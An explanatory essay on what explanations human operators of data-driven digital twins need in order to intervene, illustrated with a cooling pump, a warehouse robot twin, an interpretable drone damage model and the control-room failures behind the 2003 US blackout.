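# What explanation operators need in order to intervene in data-driven digital twins

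## What a data-driven digital twin is and what its operator must know

A digital twin is a computer model of one particular real system. Measurements from the system keep the model up to date, and people or control software use the model to decide what to do with the system. An ordinary simulation might describe a type of pump, whereas a twin describes a specific pump in one factory, including its worn impeller and this morning's flow, and changes as the pump does. The term came out of planning work at NASA around 2010, where it meant a simulation that would mirror the life of a single spacecraft or aircraft. Engineers now build twins of engines, wind farms and production lines, and researchers also apply the idea to tumours and ice sheets.

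Many digital twins have a human operator in charge, who can accept, change or stop what the model proposes or does. The system's owners rely on the operator to intervene when the model goes wrong. Intervening correctly takes some knowledge of the model and of the system behind it. It also takes time, which operators often lack.

### Models, shadows and twins

The US National Academies' survey of the field, *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024), defines a digital twin as a model that mimics the structure, context and behaviour of a system, continually takes in new data from that system, can make predictions, and informs decisions. The survey also requires that information flow both ways, from the system to the model and back.

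A stricter scheme turns on whether each of those flows is automatic. Kritzinger, Karner and colleagues (2018), in *Digital Twin in manufacturing*, sorted the literature on factories into three classes:

| | From real system to model | From model to real system |
|---|---|---|
| Digital model | By hand | By hand |
| Digital shadow | Automatic | By hand |
| Digital twin | Automatic | Automatic |

A simulation of a pump is a digital model if an engineer enters the pressure readings by hand. It becomes a digital shadow when a sensor sends the readings automatically, and a digital twin when the simulation also sets the pump's speed. Kritzinger and colleagues found plenty of work on models and shadows but little on full twins, so much of what is called a digital twin would not meet their definition.

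Bordeleau and van den Brand (2026) argue in *Missing Dimensions* that automatic control is one possible use of a twin, not part of its definition. In their view, a twin needs a two-way data link, a model that stays close to the system's present state, a faithful representation, and the ability to reason about the system through the model. By their definition, software that does all this and then advises a person is a twin. The National Academies committee also allows the return path from model to system to run through a person. This broader view blurs the line between a twin and a good monitoring screen that shows a forecast. It is also odd to require a two-way link of a model whose output ends at a display.

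The broader definition is more useful for studying what operators need, though. Under the strict scheme, a model would not count as a twin if a person must approve every recommendation it makes, and that is where an explanation most directly affects what happens next.

### What "data-driven" and "adaptive" add

Suppose a pump drives cooling water round a closed circuit, and one sensor reads the pressure the pump adds. An engineer can model that pressure from physical law. In a simple circuit it goes roughly with the square of the pump's speed, so a pump that adds 5 bar at full speed should add about 4 bar at nine tenths of that speed. A data-driven model gets the same number from a function that software fits to a year of paired speed and pressure readings, with no physical law written in. Many twins mix the two approaches. *Digital Twin AI* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a field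 moving from numerical solutions of physical equations towards such mixtures, and then towards twins that manage their systems by themselves.

When something goes wrong, an engineer can check what each term in the physical model stands for, such as the speed or density of the water, but the coefficients of a fitted function need not correspond to anything in the pump. The function's predictions are also guesses for any condition missing from its data, such as air in the pipes if the pump has never run that way. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (Endsley, 2023) points out that even the developers of machine-learned systems often do not know which features of a situation the software relies on.

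An adaptive model also changes while it is in use. Its state changes fastest, for example its running estimate of the flow, which no sensor on this pump measures. Its parameters change more slowly, so a parameter for impeller wear might rise gradually over months. Retraining changes the model most, because it replaces the fitted function that turns readings into predictions.

All this makes one simple quantity important. The residual is the difference between what a sensor reports and what the model says it should report:

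residual = measured value − predicted value

If the sensor reads 3.6 bar and the model predicts 4.0, the residual is −0.4 bar. The impeller may have worn, the sensor may have drifted, or the model may be out of date because somebody changed the coolant. The operator cannot tell which from one sensor. Adaptation can make this worse. If the software treats 3.6 bar as the truth and raises its wear estimate until the prediction matches, the residual goes back to zero and the screen looks healthy. But if the sensor was at fault, the twin now overestimates the pump's wear. *Trustworthiness in Digital Twin Systems* (Lam, van Moorsel and Pourmirza, 2026) lists unexpected model changes that go unnoticed among the risks of twins that learn continuously.

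### Approving, watching and stepping in

The phrase "in the loop" comes from control engineering. *Humanwashing* (2026), a critique of how people now use the phrase, cites an early diagram by Thomas Sheridan and colleagues that adds a branch through a person to a circuit of sensors and actuators. The paper argues that most decision software has no such circuit, because its outputs do not routinely flow back to the places its information came from. A digital twin does have one, so the phrase still has a definite meaning there.

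A human is in the loop when a decision takes effect only after a person approves it. A human is on the loop when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares the first arrangement to a gate and the second to a switch. It places the boundary between two neighbouring steps on a well-known scale of automation: at one step the computer acts if the human approves, and at the next it gives the human a limited time to veto. The two steps have opposite results when the operator is absent. Suppose the twin recommends slowing the pump to save power while the operator is out getting coffee. If the recommendation needs approval, it waits until the operator returns, but if the operator has only sixty seconds to veto it, it takes effect when the time runs out.

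The two arrangements also differ in what the operator needs from an explanation. An operator who is asked for approval is already paying attention and can be given the reasons with the request, but an operator on the loop first has to learn that there is something to look at.

The term "on the loop" is used in different ways. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report written for the US military, applies it to operations so fast or so full of data that nobody expects a person to catch an error before it happens. The person may still be able to switch the automation off or change its behaviour from outside. Baum and Laux use the term more widely, to include the operator who watches live and can intervene at once, the reviewer who reads the logs every week and adjusts the system, and the person who sets limits before the system runs.

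One operator may hold several of these positions at once. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, divide critical infrastructure by function. They would require a person's approval to restore service after a failure, and would have a person monitor steady operation and predictive maintenance. They would involve no one in balancing electrical load within milliseconds, because people are too slow. Baum and Laux stress that a supervisor needs information, ability and authority as well as the position itself, and European law has begun to require these for high-risk systems.

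An intervention is any act by the operator that changes the outcome. For the cooling pump the possibilities are:

- Rejecting or altering advice. The operator keeps the pump at full speed, or slows it by half as much as the twin recommends.
- Taking manual control. The operator sets the speed by hand and goes on doing so.
- Stopping the system. The operator shuts the pump down, or cuts the twin off from it and leaves it running at a fixed speed.
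- Correcting the data or the model. The operator marks the sensor as faulty, brings back last month's version of the model, or asks for retraining.

These interventions call for different amounts of knowledge. Stopping takes the least, in plants where stopping is safe. To reject advice, an operator needs only a good reason to doubt it. Manual control takes practised skill and knowledge of what the plant is doing at that moment. Correcting a model takes the most knowledge, and the correction often comes too late for the decision at hand. The system's design also limits which interventions are possible. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) requires that fully automatic control be able to drop back, after a fault, to lower levels of automation that give people fine-grained control. Without those levels, an operator who sees exactly what is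 wrong may only be able to switch the system off.

### The time budget

The time budget is the time between the first sign of a problem and the last moment at which an intervention still helps. Suppose the pump begins to lose flow, and the machine it cools will overheat 30 minutes after the first dip in pressure. A spare pump needs 5 minutes to restore cooling, so the operator must start it by minute 25, which makes the time budget 25 minutes. If the alarm sounds at minute 10, the operator has 15 minutes left to understand the problem, choose a response and carry it out, and an explanation that takes 5 minutes to read uses a third of that time.

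The time operators have to act varies widely, even for one machine. Slow wear on the same pump might leave days to plan a repair. The National Academies committee gives the examples of a twin that controls a wind farm in real time and a twin of an aircraft engine that engineers may update after each flight and use to schedule maintenance.

For failures that leave little time to intervene, *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) set limits, based on process plants and flight decks, that still apply. If a failure runs its course within a few seconds and without warning, only a reliable automatic response will work. If nobody can build one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the plant should not be built. If the process can run without intervention for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening, manual shutdown is an option. Between these cases, operators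 can sometimes gain time with responses they have practised on a realistic simulator. Some systems, such as an aircraft in flight, cannot be shut down, so a person or an automatic system must stabilise them.

A twin can give the operator more time to act by forecasting trouble before any alarm goes off, but it can also reduce that time. Bainbridge noted that automatic control may hide a developing fault. If the pump has a slow leak and the controller keeps raising its speed to hold the pressure steady, the pressure trace stays flat until the motor reaches its maximum speed. By then, the operator has lost most of the time available to act without seeing an abnormal pressure reading.

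### What automation leaves to people

Bainbridge's larger argument is that automation makes operators worse at the jobs it leaves them. Designers who regard people as unreliable automate as much as possible and leave operators whatever proved too hard to automate. In practice, that means watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

Taking over needs skills that fade without use. A practised operator brings a process to a new level in a few smooth moves, while one who is out of practice overshoots, makes the process oscillate, and then cannot easily tell whether the fault or the corrections are causing the oscillation. Knowledge of the plant fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Operators also need to know what the plant is doing right now. Bainbridge reports that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their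 shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who must act quickly after hours of automatic running has had no such preparation, and the unusual conditions that forced the takeover demand more skill than an ordinary day.

Monitoring is no easier, because people cannot pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Alarms are therefore needed, and someone has to notice when they fail. A deeper difficulty is that computers are often used because they can weigh more variables, faster, than a person can, so the operator cannot check their decisions in real time. The operator can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable, which Bainbridge calls an impossible task wherever human judgement was inadequate to begin with.

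Forty years later, Endsley finds that the argument still holds, and restates it as an "automation conundrum": the more automation a system has, and the more reliable it is, the less likely its overseers are to be aware of critical information and able to take over. With learning systems, an operator's idea of how the model works can also go out of date without the operator knowing. The argument shows that designers cannot count on the operator as a backup merely because one is present. It does not show that automation makes plants more dangerous overall, because if failures become rare enough, there may still be fewer accidents even if people handle each failure worse.

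Bainbridge's remedies included a period of hands-on control in each shift and practice on simulators. She also proposed that if people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them by methods and criteria, and at a pace, that people can follow, even if this is less efficient. That proposal now reads like an early case for explainable models. An explanation added to a model afterwards is a weaker remedy. It can show operators what the plant and the twin are doing, and over time it may build their knowledge of both, but it will not restore their feel for the controls.

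### Four questions before stepping in

When making a decision, an operator needs what researchers in human performance call situation awareness. Endsley's definition from the late 1980s divides it into three levels. The first is perceiving what is there, such as that the pressure is 3.6 bar and the twin has just raised the pump's speed. The second is comprehending what this means, for instance that the circuit is probably leaking. The third is projecting what will happen next, such as the machine overheating within half an hour. An operator may have only the first level, and be able to read every number on the screen without realizing that there is a leak.

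An operator who uses a twin needs this awareness of both the real system and the model of it. This raises four questions, each needing a different form of explanation.

| Question | What addresses it | For the pump |
|---|---|---|
| Is the model still in step with the real system? | Residuals, along with the model's own estimate of its uncertainty | Measured 3.6 bar, predicted 4.0 bar |
| What does it expect to happen? | A forecast on the display, with the system's own next steps | Machine reaches its temperature limit in 25 minutes |
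| Why does it propose this action? | A feature attribution, which gives each input a share of the credit for a prediction, or a contrastive explanation, which tells why the model gave this output and not a named alternative | "Start the spare pump" and not "raise the speed", because the motor is near its limit |
| What will happen if I do something else? | A what-if explanation, a simulated forecast of what would follow from each of several actions | Spare pump: peak of 60 °C. Waiting: 95 °C |

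Sanneman and Shah (2022), in *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI)*, similarly sort explanations by Endsley's levels. Explanations of what a system did support perception; explanations of why it did so (including contrastive ones) support comprehension; and explanations of what it will do next, or would do in other circumstances, support projection. Their framework deals with the software's behaviour and has no separate level for whether the model still matches the world. The National Academies report on human-AI teams comes closer to addressing this question. Drawing on work by Endsley and Jones, it links each level to a type of uncertainty, from missing or conflicting sensor data to doubtful projections, and adds uncertainty about whether the chosen action will work.

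An operator should first know whether the model matches the system, because the other answers depend on it. If the pressure sensor has failed, a feature attribution may accurately show that the low reading drove the recommendation. The operator may well find this explanation convincing, even though the recommendation is based on a faulty reading. What-if forecasts are less vulnerable in one respect, because an error that shifts every option by the same amount does not change which option is best. However, an operator who does not know that the model no longer matches the system cannot tell whether the error is of this kind.

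The time available limits how many of these questions an operator can ask. The same National Academies report distinguishes transparency, a live display of what the system is doing and about to do, from explanation, a retrospective account of the reasons for an action or recommendation. When operators have only minutes, the committee expects them to decide from the live display, and explanations would mainly improve their understanding for the next occasion. With more time, operators can use both to make the decision.

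Researchers disagree about how much a data-driven twin should explain while operators are using it. Some argue that systems that learn need to be more transparent during operation, because operators' understanding of them will often be out of date. Others argue that operators under pressure have no attention to spare for reviewing a model, so the explanation has to come in training beforehand or in a review afterwards. Training works less well when the model is adaptive, because it teaches operators about the version that was running at the time of the course.

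## A warehouse twin: which of its decisions need explaining, and when

A twin that manages a busy site may change something every few seconds, far too often for anyone to read an explanation of each change, so its designers have to choose which changes to explain and when. In *Explainable Human-in-the-loop Dynamic Data-Driven Digital Twins* (2022), Zhang, Bahsoon and colleagues work out which decisions need explaining in a warehouse where mobile robots collect and deliver goods. To decide when to explain them, they draw on separate work about the drawbacks of making an operator wait.

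### Local rules and a view of the whole floor

A software agent on each robot decides which task to take and which other robots to work with. The agents follow rules that may work well when the warehouse is quiet but badly when it is busy. For example, if each robot takes the nearest waiting order, it travels less when orders are few, but when many orders come from the same shelves, the robots queue in one aisle. An agent could adjust its own rule, but it has information only about its own part of the floor and may have little battery power or computing capacity to spare. Zhang and colleagues therefore use a digital twin of the whole warehouse, which simulates the effects of different rules and then changes the rules the robots follow.

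The simulation runs the same agent software as the robots, so it needs to copy what they have learned as well as their positions and battery levels. Two robots side by side with equal charge may choose different partners because they have learned different things about which ones are useful to work with. In a companion paper, *Knowledge Equivalence in Digital Twins of Intelligent Systems* (2022), each agent stores this knowledge as a network of weighted links, and the twin is updated when its copy drifts too far from the original. In an evaluation on a network of smart cameras, comparing knowledge led to fewer unnecessary updates than comparing states.

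As described, this is a twin in the strict sense. The paper places the operator in the loop, and some decisions need a person to carry them out. But the controllers can also act alone while the operator watches for faulty decisions and steps in, which is closer to being on the loop. Industry seems to prefer this second arrangement. According to *Guidelines for Artifacts to Support Industry-Relevant Research on Self-Adaptation* (2022), practitioners want people to supervise self-adaptive systems without becoming a bottleneck by taking part in every change.

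Supervision is difficult when a good decision can look like a mistake. Zhang and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to maximize long-term reward. Such software may take a loss now for a larger gain later, for instance by leaving a robot idle near the loading dock ten minutes before a big shipment arrives. An operator who sees only the idle robot cannot tell whether the idleness is part of a plan or a fault in the twin.

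### What each controller has to explain

The design divides the twin's decisions among three controllers.

| Controller | What it changes | What the operator needs to know | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor Reconfigurator | Which data the twin collects, and how | What the change is for and what it gains | A camera goes to high resolution because the twin needs more detail before changing a rule |
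| Model Updater | The simulation's state, its parameters, or its copy of the robots' knowledge | Why the change should bring the model closer to the real warehouse | Expected travel time in one aisle rises because recent trips took longer |
| Behaviour Optimiser | The robots' rules | Why the new rule is better than the alternatives | Robots avoid an aisle because a detour is faster |

The Sensor Reconfigurator can change where the data come from, how often a sensor reports, how detailed its images are and where it sits. It can also send a person to inspect something and report back. An operator could easily mistake some of these changes for faults. If a sensor stops reporting, it may have broken, or the twin may have put it to sleep to save energy because other data predict its readings well enough.

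The Model Updater's task is harder in a warehouse than in many other settings. Engineers often estimate a system's hidden state with methods such as the Kalman filter, which blends a model's prediction with a noisy measurement. These methods suit systems that numerical equations describe well, but a warehouse changes in separate events, such as a robot picking up a box, and the robots make their own decisions. Zhang and colleagues point to an earlier method that could help explain why a model needs updating. One statistical model detects unusual differences between the sensor data and the twin, and another sorts them into types. This tells the operator what kind of mismatch has occurred but does not correct it.

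The Behaviour Optimiser has the most visible effect, since it changes what the robots do. If its data are too poor to justify a new rule, it can request better data from the Sensor Reconfigurator.

Niloofar, Lazarova-Molnar and colleagues (2023), in *A General Framework for Human-in-the-Loop Cognitive Digital Twins*, build on the warehouse paper but suggest that a twin may not need to explain the automatic feedback that keeps its model accurate. They consider explanation vital once the twin acts to improve the real system. Leaving model updates unexplained would spare the operator many messages, but the Behaviour Optimiser relies on the updated model, so a mistake in an update can later lead to a bad order to the robots.

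### Tracing a bad rule back to a faulty sensor

Zhang and colleagues describe how such a mistake could begin. As with the cooling pump, a faulty sensor can set off a needless recalibration. In their example the harm is wasted computing, because calibration takes a lot of it. The harm could also be greater. Suppose robots take 40 seconds to drive down aisle 4, a reader at the far end records when each one leaves, and the reader's clock jumps ahead by 20 seconds.

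1. The readings now show trips of 60 seconds where the model predicts 40, a residual of 20 seconds.
2. The Model Updater treats the readings as correct and raises the expected travel time to 60 seconds. The residual returns to zero.
3. The Behaviour Optimiser compares aisle 4, at 60 seconds, with a detour through aisle 6, at 50 seconds. It tells the robots to take the detour.
4. Every trip now takes 50 seconds when it could take 40.

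An operator who asks why the robots avoid aisle 4 learns that the detour is 10 seconds faster. This accurately describes the Behaviour Optimiser's reasoning but gives the operator no reason to intervene. To find the fault, the operator also has to learn that the Model Updater raised the travel time for aisle 4 this morning, and that it based this change on data from a single reader. The robots' logs still show trips of 40 seconds. The operator can then mark the reader as faulty, restore the old travel time and cancel the detour.

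Each explanation therefore needs a link to the data and earlier decisions behind it. Following that link can give the operator reason to suspect the sensor, but it does not prove that the sensor is at fault. Spilled goods in aisle 4 would slow the robots and produce the same chain of decisions, so the operator needs independent evidence, such as the robots' logs or a walk to the aisle. The operator also needs to check quickly, because once the robots avoid aisle 4, they make no new trips there that could contradict the estimate.

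Simple warnings about data quality help with some faults. *AI Explainability Methods in Digital Twins* (Kreuzer, Papapetrou and Zdravkovic, 2024) describes a twin of a smart building whose dashboard shows the number of outliers in the sensor data, as a possible sign that a sensor is wearing out. Such a count would catch a reader that produces occasional wild values, but it could miss the fast clock, which shifts every reading by the same amount. Power-grid operators have long used statistical tests on residuals to find faulty sensors. Software can also do part of the tracing. *XSA eXplainable Self Adaptation* (2022) presents an automated proof of concept in robotics that explains successful and unsuccessful adaptations in terms people can understand.

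### Models that people can read

Zhang and colleagues take their explanations from goal models and from interpretable machine learning, which uses models whose workings a person can follow directly. Their example of interpretable machine learning is a twin of a drone. *Toward predictive digital twins via component-based reduced-order models and interpretable machine learning* (Kapteyn, Knezevic and Willcox, January 2020) introduced the twin, and *From Physics-Based Models to Predictive Digital Twins via Interpretable Machine Learning* (Kapteyn and Willcox, 2020) gives detailed results.

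The drone has a wingspan of 12 feet (3.7 metres), and its twin estimates how badly the right wing is damaged. The researchers picked two regions of the wing and let each lose 0, 20, 40, 60 or 80 per cent of its stiffness, which gave a library of 25 physical models. For each model they simulated the readings of strain gauges, which measure how much the wing's surface stretches or compresses. They then added random noise to each model's readings 100 times, producing 2,500 examples of readings paired with known damage.

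From 70 per cent of these examples, software then learned classification trees. A classification tree is a series of questions, such as whether the strain at gauge 1 exceeds some threshold, in which each answer leads to another question or to a final label. Here the label is the amount of damage. The researchers trained one tree for each region, and the two labels together pick one of the 25 models as the current twin. In general, the method looks for the tree T that minimises

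R(T) + α|T|

where R(T) is the tree's error on the training examples, |T| is the number of splits, and α sets how heavily to penalise complexity. In the drone experiments the researchers set α to zero and capped the size of the tree directly.

For the region nearer the body of the drone, a tree with at most three levels of questions and only two gauges mislabelled 3.3 per cent of the training examples. Letting each question combine both gauges cut this to 1.1 per cent but made the tree harder to read. For the smaller region nearer the wing tip, a tree of the same depth, also with two gauges, mislabelled 64.4 per cent of the test examples, and its estimate of lost stiffness was off by about 21 percentage points on average.

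Both trees are about equally easy to read, so an operator could follow every step of the second one and still reach the wrong answer most of the time. These errors matter because the drone switches from sharp turns to gentler ones when either region appears to have lost more than 40 per cent of its stiffness. An operator therefore needs the tree's error rate as well as its reasoning. The tree can provide some of this information itself. If 75 per cent of the training examples that reached an end point came from one damage model and 25 per cent from another, the tree can report those proportions instead of a single label.

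The drone study involved no operator. In a simulated flight past three obstacles, the aircraft chose its own path using both of these trees. Kapteyn and Willcox left sensor failures to future work, including whether a readable tree would help anyone detect them. The study shows that a twin can choose its model in a way people can inspect, but it doesn't show that they will catch mistakes by doing so.

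### Goals and the assumptions behind them

A goal model sets out what a system is for, the different ways it could achieve this, and how each affects other requirements such as cost or safety. While the system runs, software can use the model to show how far each requirement is met and why the system chose its current method. *Self-explanation in Adaptive Systems* (Bencomo, Welsh and colleagues, 2012) illustrates this with a robot vacuum cleaner. Cleaning at night uses cheaper electricity, but someone who gets up in the dark might trip over the robot. The designers choose night cleaning because they assume tripping is unlikely. The robot checks this assumption with its sensors, and if a light comes on or something bumps into it, it switches to cleaning when the flat is empty.

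The owners notice that their electricity bill is higher than expected. The goal model lets the robot explain that it must avoid tripping people, and that it could not clean at night because the occupants kept turning on the lights. They learn more from this than from a log of sensor events, because it connects the events to a requirement. They can then decide whether they agree with the trade-off. In the example, they ask the developer to make the robot wait for two interrupted nights before changing its schedule.

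Bencomo and colleagues also applied the method to GridStix, a network of battery-powered sensors that predicted floods on a river in north-west England. Its designers had assumed that Bluetooth would be too unreliable during floods, so they chose Wi-Fi, which uses more power. In a simulation based on data from the real network, the software detected that Bluetooth was as reliable as Wi-Fi and switched to it. With 30 per cent cloud cover over the solar panels, the network lasted about 250 hours instead of 180. Above roughly 40 per cent cover, the switch brought no benefit. The goal model could trace the switch back to the failed assumption, but the researchers did not test whether operators understood this explanation better than an ordinary log.

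In the warehouse, the requirements might include fast delivery and a limit on the twin's computing load. From a goal model, the operator could learn that a robot is idle because the twin is making fewer deliveries now so it can handle a shipment at three o'clock. The model would not show that the reader in aisle 4 is faulty. The twin would calculate that the detour shortens trips from 60 seconds to 50, so the goal model would show delivery speed improving. The operator needs to compare that forecast with the actual delivery times, which got longer.

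### What-if simulation and its cost

Zhang and colleagues regard a what-if simulation as largely self-explanatory, because it already contrasts the decision with an alternative. If the twin shows that its new rule leads to 20 late orders and the old rule to 35, the operator has a reason to prefer the new one. The twin must run these comparisons to choose a rule, so showing the best few results takes little extra computing.

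Simulating every alternative can take a very long time, though. If the robots follow ten rules with three possible settings each, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations. At two seconds per simulation, one computer would need about 33 hours to try them all. Zhang and colleagues suggest using search algorithms to find good options without trying every one. The operator should then know that the recommendation is only the best of the options the twin tried, and that the twin may not have tried the one they favour.

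Letting the operator add an alternative and run it would help. *Towards Self-Explainable Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) proposes an early framework for software that explains itself, which includes what-if queries of this kind and lets people ask follow-up questions. In the example above, one extra simulation takes two seconds. But the error in aisle 4 affects only one of the two routes, so running that comparison again gives the same wrong answer. A comparison also doesn't explain why one option wins, so the operator might need to see where the robots queue in each simulation.

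### From design to practice

In the warehouse paper, Zhang and colleagues present an architecture but do not test it on users. Their implementation is a prototype simulation of the warehouse, built with the commercial package AnyLogic. They propose judging the design by working through scenarios, and leave the effect of explanations on people's behaviour to future work.

Later work has developed parts of the idea. Niloofar and colleagues identify more points at which people could help build and correct a twin. Kreuzer and colleagues used ten days of data from 106 carbon dioxide sensors to compare forecasting algorithms for their smart building, and rated each algorithm's explainability against a list of properties. Neither paper shows whether an operator would intervene more accurately. Twins already coordinate robots in real warehouses. Werner reports in *AI-Based Digital Twin Coordinates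 Warehouse Robots* that the Otto Group, a German retailer, has introduced one across its logistics operations, though this system is separate from the one Zhang and colleagues propose.

### When an explanation is worth the wait

Even a good explanation takes time to read, and the problem may get worse in the meantime. Li, Cámara and colleagues (2020), in *Reasoning about When to Provide Explanation for Human-in-the-loop Self-Adaptive Systems*, model this trade-off by assuming that an explanation makes the operator more likely to act correctly but delays the action. Their software can include an explanation as a step in its plan, and does so when that improves the expected result. It determines this using probabilistic model checking, which calculates how likely different outcomes are. Their example is a news website that may be under attack from a flood of fake requests.

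The following rule is a simplification of this idea, not the formula that Li and colleagues use. Let V be the value of a successful intervention, p₀ the chance of success without an explanation and p₁ the chance with one. Each minute of delay costs c, and the explanation takes d minutes. Acting at once is worth p₀V on average, and explaining first is worth p₁V − cd. It pays to explain first if

(p₁ − p₀) · V > c · d

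Suppose V = 100, p₀ = 0.60, p₁ = 0.85 and c = 5. The explanation adds 0.25 × 100 = 25 to the expected value, and each minute it takes subtracts 5, so explaining is worthwhile if it takes less than five minutes. A two-minute explanation gives a net gain of 15, and a six-minute one gives a net loss of 5. For an experienced operator with a 0.80 chance of success unaided, the explanation would add only 5, so it would need to take less than one minute.

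The rule helps explain some of the advice in this field. *Cases for Explainable Software Systems* (2021) holds that people need explanations more when a situation is complex, costly or rare. A costly situation has a larger V, and a rare one usually has a lower p₀ because the operator has had no practice. Complexity has a mixed effect because it lowers p₀ but also makes the explanation longer. *Reasoning about Human Participation in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2015), an earlier study from the same line of research as Li's, adds that training and fatigue change both a person's chance of success and the time a task takes.

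In the warehouse, the rule favours explaining changes to the robots' behaviour before they take effect, because a bad change across the whole floor can do a lot of harm and the robots can usually carry on as before while the operator reads. When a sensor goes to sleep to save energy, a log entry is probably enough. Small calibrations could also go in the log, but a large one that depends on a single sensor should be brought to the operator's attention. Zhang and colleagues propose a component that would make such choices automatically, perhaps by working out beforehand how much explanation each state of the system requires.

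The rule leaves out hard deadlines. If robots will block a fire exit in six minutes and clearing them takes three, a four-minute explanation passes the test above but leaves the operator too little time to act. The rule also treats the loss per minute as fixed. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (1999) describes the loss from delay as a rate that can change over time. An operator may be able to reduce that rate before reading the explanation. If slowing the robots cuts the loss from 5 a minute to 1, an explanation can take up to 25 minutes and still be worthwhile.

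Preparation can shorten the delay. Michael, Schwammberger and Wortmann, in *Explaining Cyber-Physical System Behavior with Digital Twins* (2024), build a tree of possible explanations before the twin starts operating, so the software only has to find the right path through it. The operator still has to read the result, but can also do some of the learning in advance. Li, Cámara and colleagues, in *Hey! Preparing Humans to do Tasks in Self-adaptive Systems* (2021), extend the earlier work to preparing people before they have to act.

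An explanation can also arrive in parts. *Timing the Message* (2025) tests messages that give an instruction and then the reason. In a cooking task, "Go down, all stations occupied" takes five time steps to deliver, but the person starts moving after two. A warehouse operator might hear "Pause the detour" first and "the reader in aisle 4 may be faulty" afterwards. This works only if the instruction is safe to follow before the reason arrives.

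Another option is to explain only when someone asks, which *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (2026), a survey, calls the simplest approach. This avoids unwanted interruptions, which the rule does not account for because it is applied to each explanation separately. Forty explanations of two minutes each would take up 80 minutes of a shift, even if each were worthwhile on its own, and Zhang and colleagues warn that frequent requests to confirm trivial decisions will annoy people. But an operator who does not suspect a problem has no reason to ask for an explanation.

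Finally, designers rarely know p₀ and p₁, and an explanation can lower the chance of success. *Model-Based Explanation For Human-in-the-Loop Security* (2020), a project report by Li's group, lists bad human judgement among the possible downsides of explaining. If the detour around aisle 4 is a mistake, an operator who doubts it might cancel it on instinct, but accept it after reading that it saves 10 seconds a trip. Then p₁ is lower than p₀, and even an explanation that took no time to read would do harm.

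## Power-grid control rooms: knowing whether the model still matches the grid

Operators of a high-voltage power grid who doubt the twin can rarely go and look, as a warehouse operator can, because their lines run across whole regions. They rely on meters and on a computer model that software fits to the meters' readings. On 14 August 2003, staff at two control centres in the American Midwest lost track of their grid when software of this kind failed. About 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario then lost power, and some parts of the United States did not get it back for four days.

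The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces the blackout to northern Ohio, where three major lines touched overgrown trees and shut down within 36 minutes. None was carrying more than its emergency rating. The control-room staff might have contained the damage if they had known the lines were out.

### A live model of the grid

The model in a control room is a state estimator, a forerunner of today's digital twins. Meters cover only some of the grid's equipment, and their readings contain errors. The estimator combines these readings with a map of how the lines connect and which are in service to calculate the voltage at every junction and the power flowing along every line.

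Operators use the result for contingency analysis, which simulates the loss of each line or generator separately. For each loss, the software recalculates the flows and checks whether anything else would overload. Engineers call a grid "N−1 secure" if it can withstand the loss of any one element. If the analysis finds a loss that the grid could not withstand, operators should act before it happens.

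Kritzinger and colleagues would class the estimator as a digital shadow because people act on the grid themselves. It is a physical model rather than a data-driven one, though its state changes every few minutes. It can go wrong if a meter gives a bad reading or if the map still shows a line in service after it has shut down.

### The afternoon of 14 August

The utility FirstEnergy ran the lines around Cleveland and Akron. The Midwest ISO (MISO) oversaw the reliability of the wider region and normally ran a state estimator every five minutes. AEP, a neighbouring utility, and PJM, which oversaw AEP's reliability, could see parts of the same network.

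| Time | What happened | What staff did not know |
|---|---|---|
| 12:15 | MISO's estimator produces a poor fit | The map shows a line in service that is out |
| 13:07 | An MISO analyst has corrected the map and run both tools by hand, and goes to lunch | The five-minute schedule is still switched off |
| 14:02 | The Stuart–Atlanta line in southern Ohio shuts down | MISO's map still shows it in service |
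| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's alarm software stalls | Nobody in the control room realises that alarms have stopped |
| 14:40 | MISO staff switch the schedule back on, but the estimator cannot find a solution | Which part of the map is wrong |
| 14:54 | FirstEnergy's backup server fails, 13 minutes after the main one | The IT staff get automatic pages but do not tell the operators |
| 15:05 | The Harding–Chamberlin line shuts down | Neither FirstEnergy nor MISO notices |
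| 15:08 | FirstEnergy's IT staff restart the main server and believe they have fixed it | The alarms are still frozen |
| 15:32 | The Hanna–Juniper line shuts down | FirstEnergy gets no alarm; MISO sees an overload but not its cause |
| 15:41 | The Star–South Canton line shuts down; MISO's contingency analysis works again | FirstEnergy's IT staff learn of the alarm problem only at 15:42 |
| 16:04 | MISO's tools return to automatic operation | The cascade of failures is about two minutes away |

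FirstEnergy's operators had no reason to suspect the alarm software, because a screen without alarms looks the same whether the grid is healthy or the software has stalled. The rest of the control system generally kept collecting correct data, so the operators could have checked the lines screen by screen if they had known they needed to.

FirstEnergy's operators had clues that their alarm system had failed. At 14:32 AEP telephoned to report that the Star–South Canton line had briefly shut down and come back. The FirstEnergy operator dismissed the report because nothing in the control room's own tools matched it. Later the pens on several chart recorders drew flat lines for lack of new data, and investigators found no sign that anyone noticed. An alarm system can be set up to raise an alarm when it fails, but FirstEnergy's had no such function.

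MISO's failure was easier to notice but harder to diagnose. By 15:09 a MISO engineer had correctly identified the Stuart–Atlanta line as the likely problem, but an operator mistakenly replied that it was in service. The engineer spent another 20 minutes trying to make the model work on that assumption. Then the operator telephoned PJM, which confirmed that the line was out, and the estimator soon found a solution. According to the task force, losing the line did not significantly affect power flow around Cleveland. It mattered only because its wrong status in the model stopped the estimator from working for the whole region.

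MISO also had a tool that monitored selected groups of lines, and this one kept producing results. Its map still included the Harding–Chamberlin line, which had already shut down, so it predicted no overload if Hanna–Juniper failed next. MISO had received a signal when Harding–Chamberlin shut down, but the software displayed it as a change in a circuit breaker, and operators had to look up which line the breaker belonged to. They found out about the loss from the log that evening.

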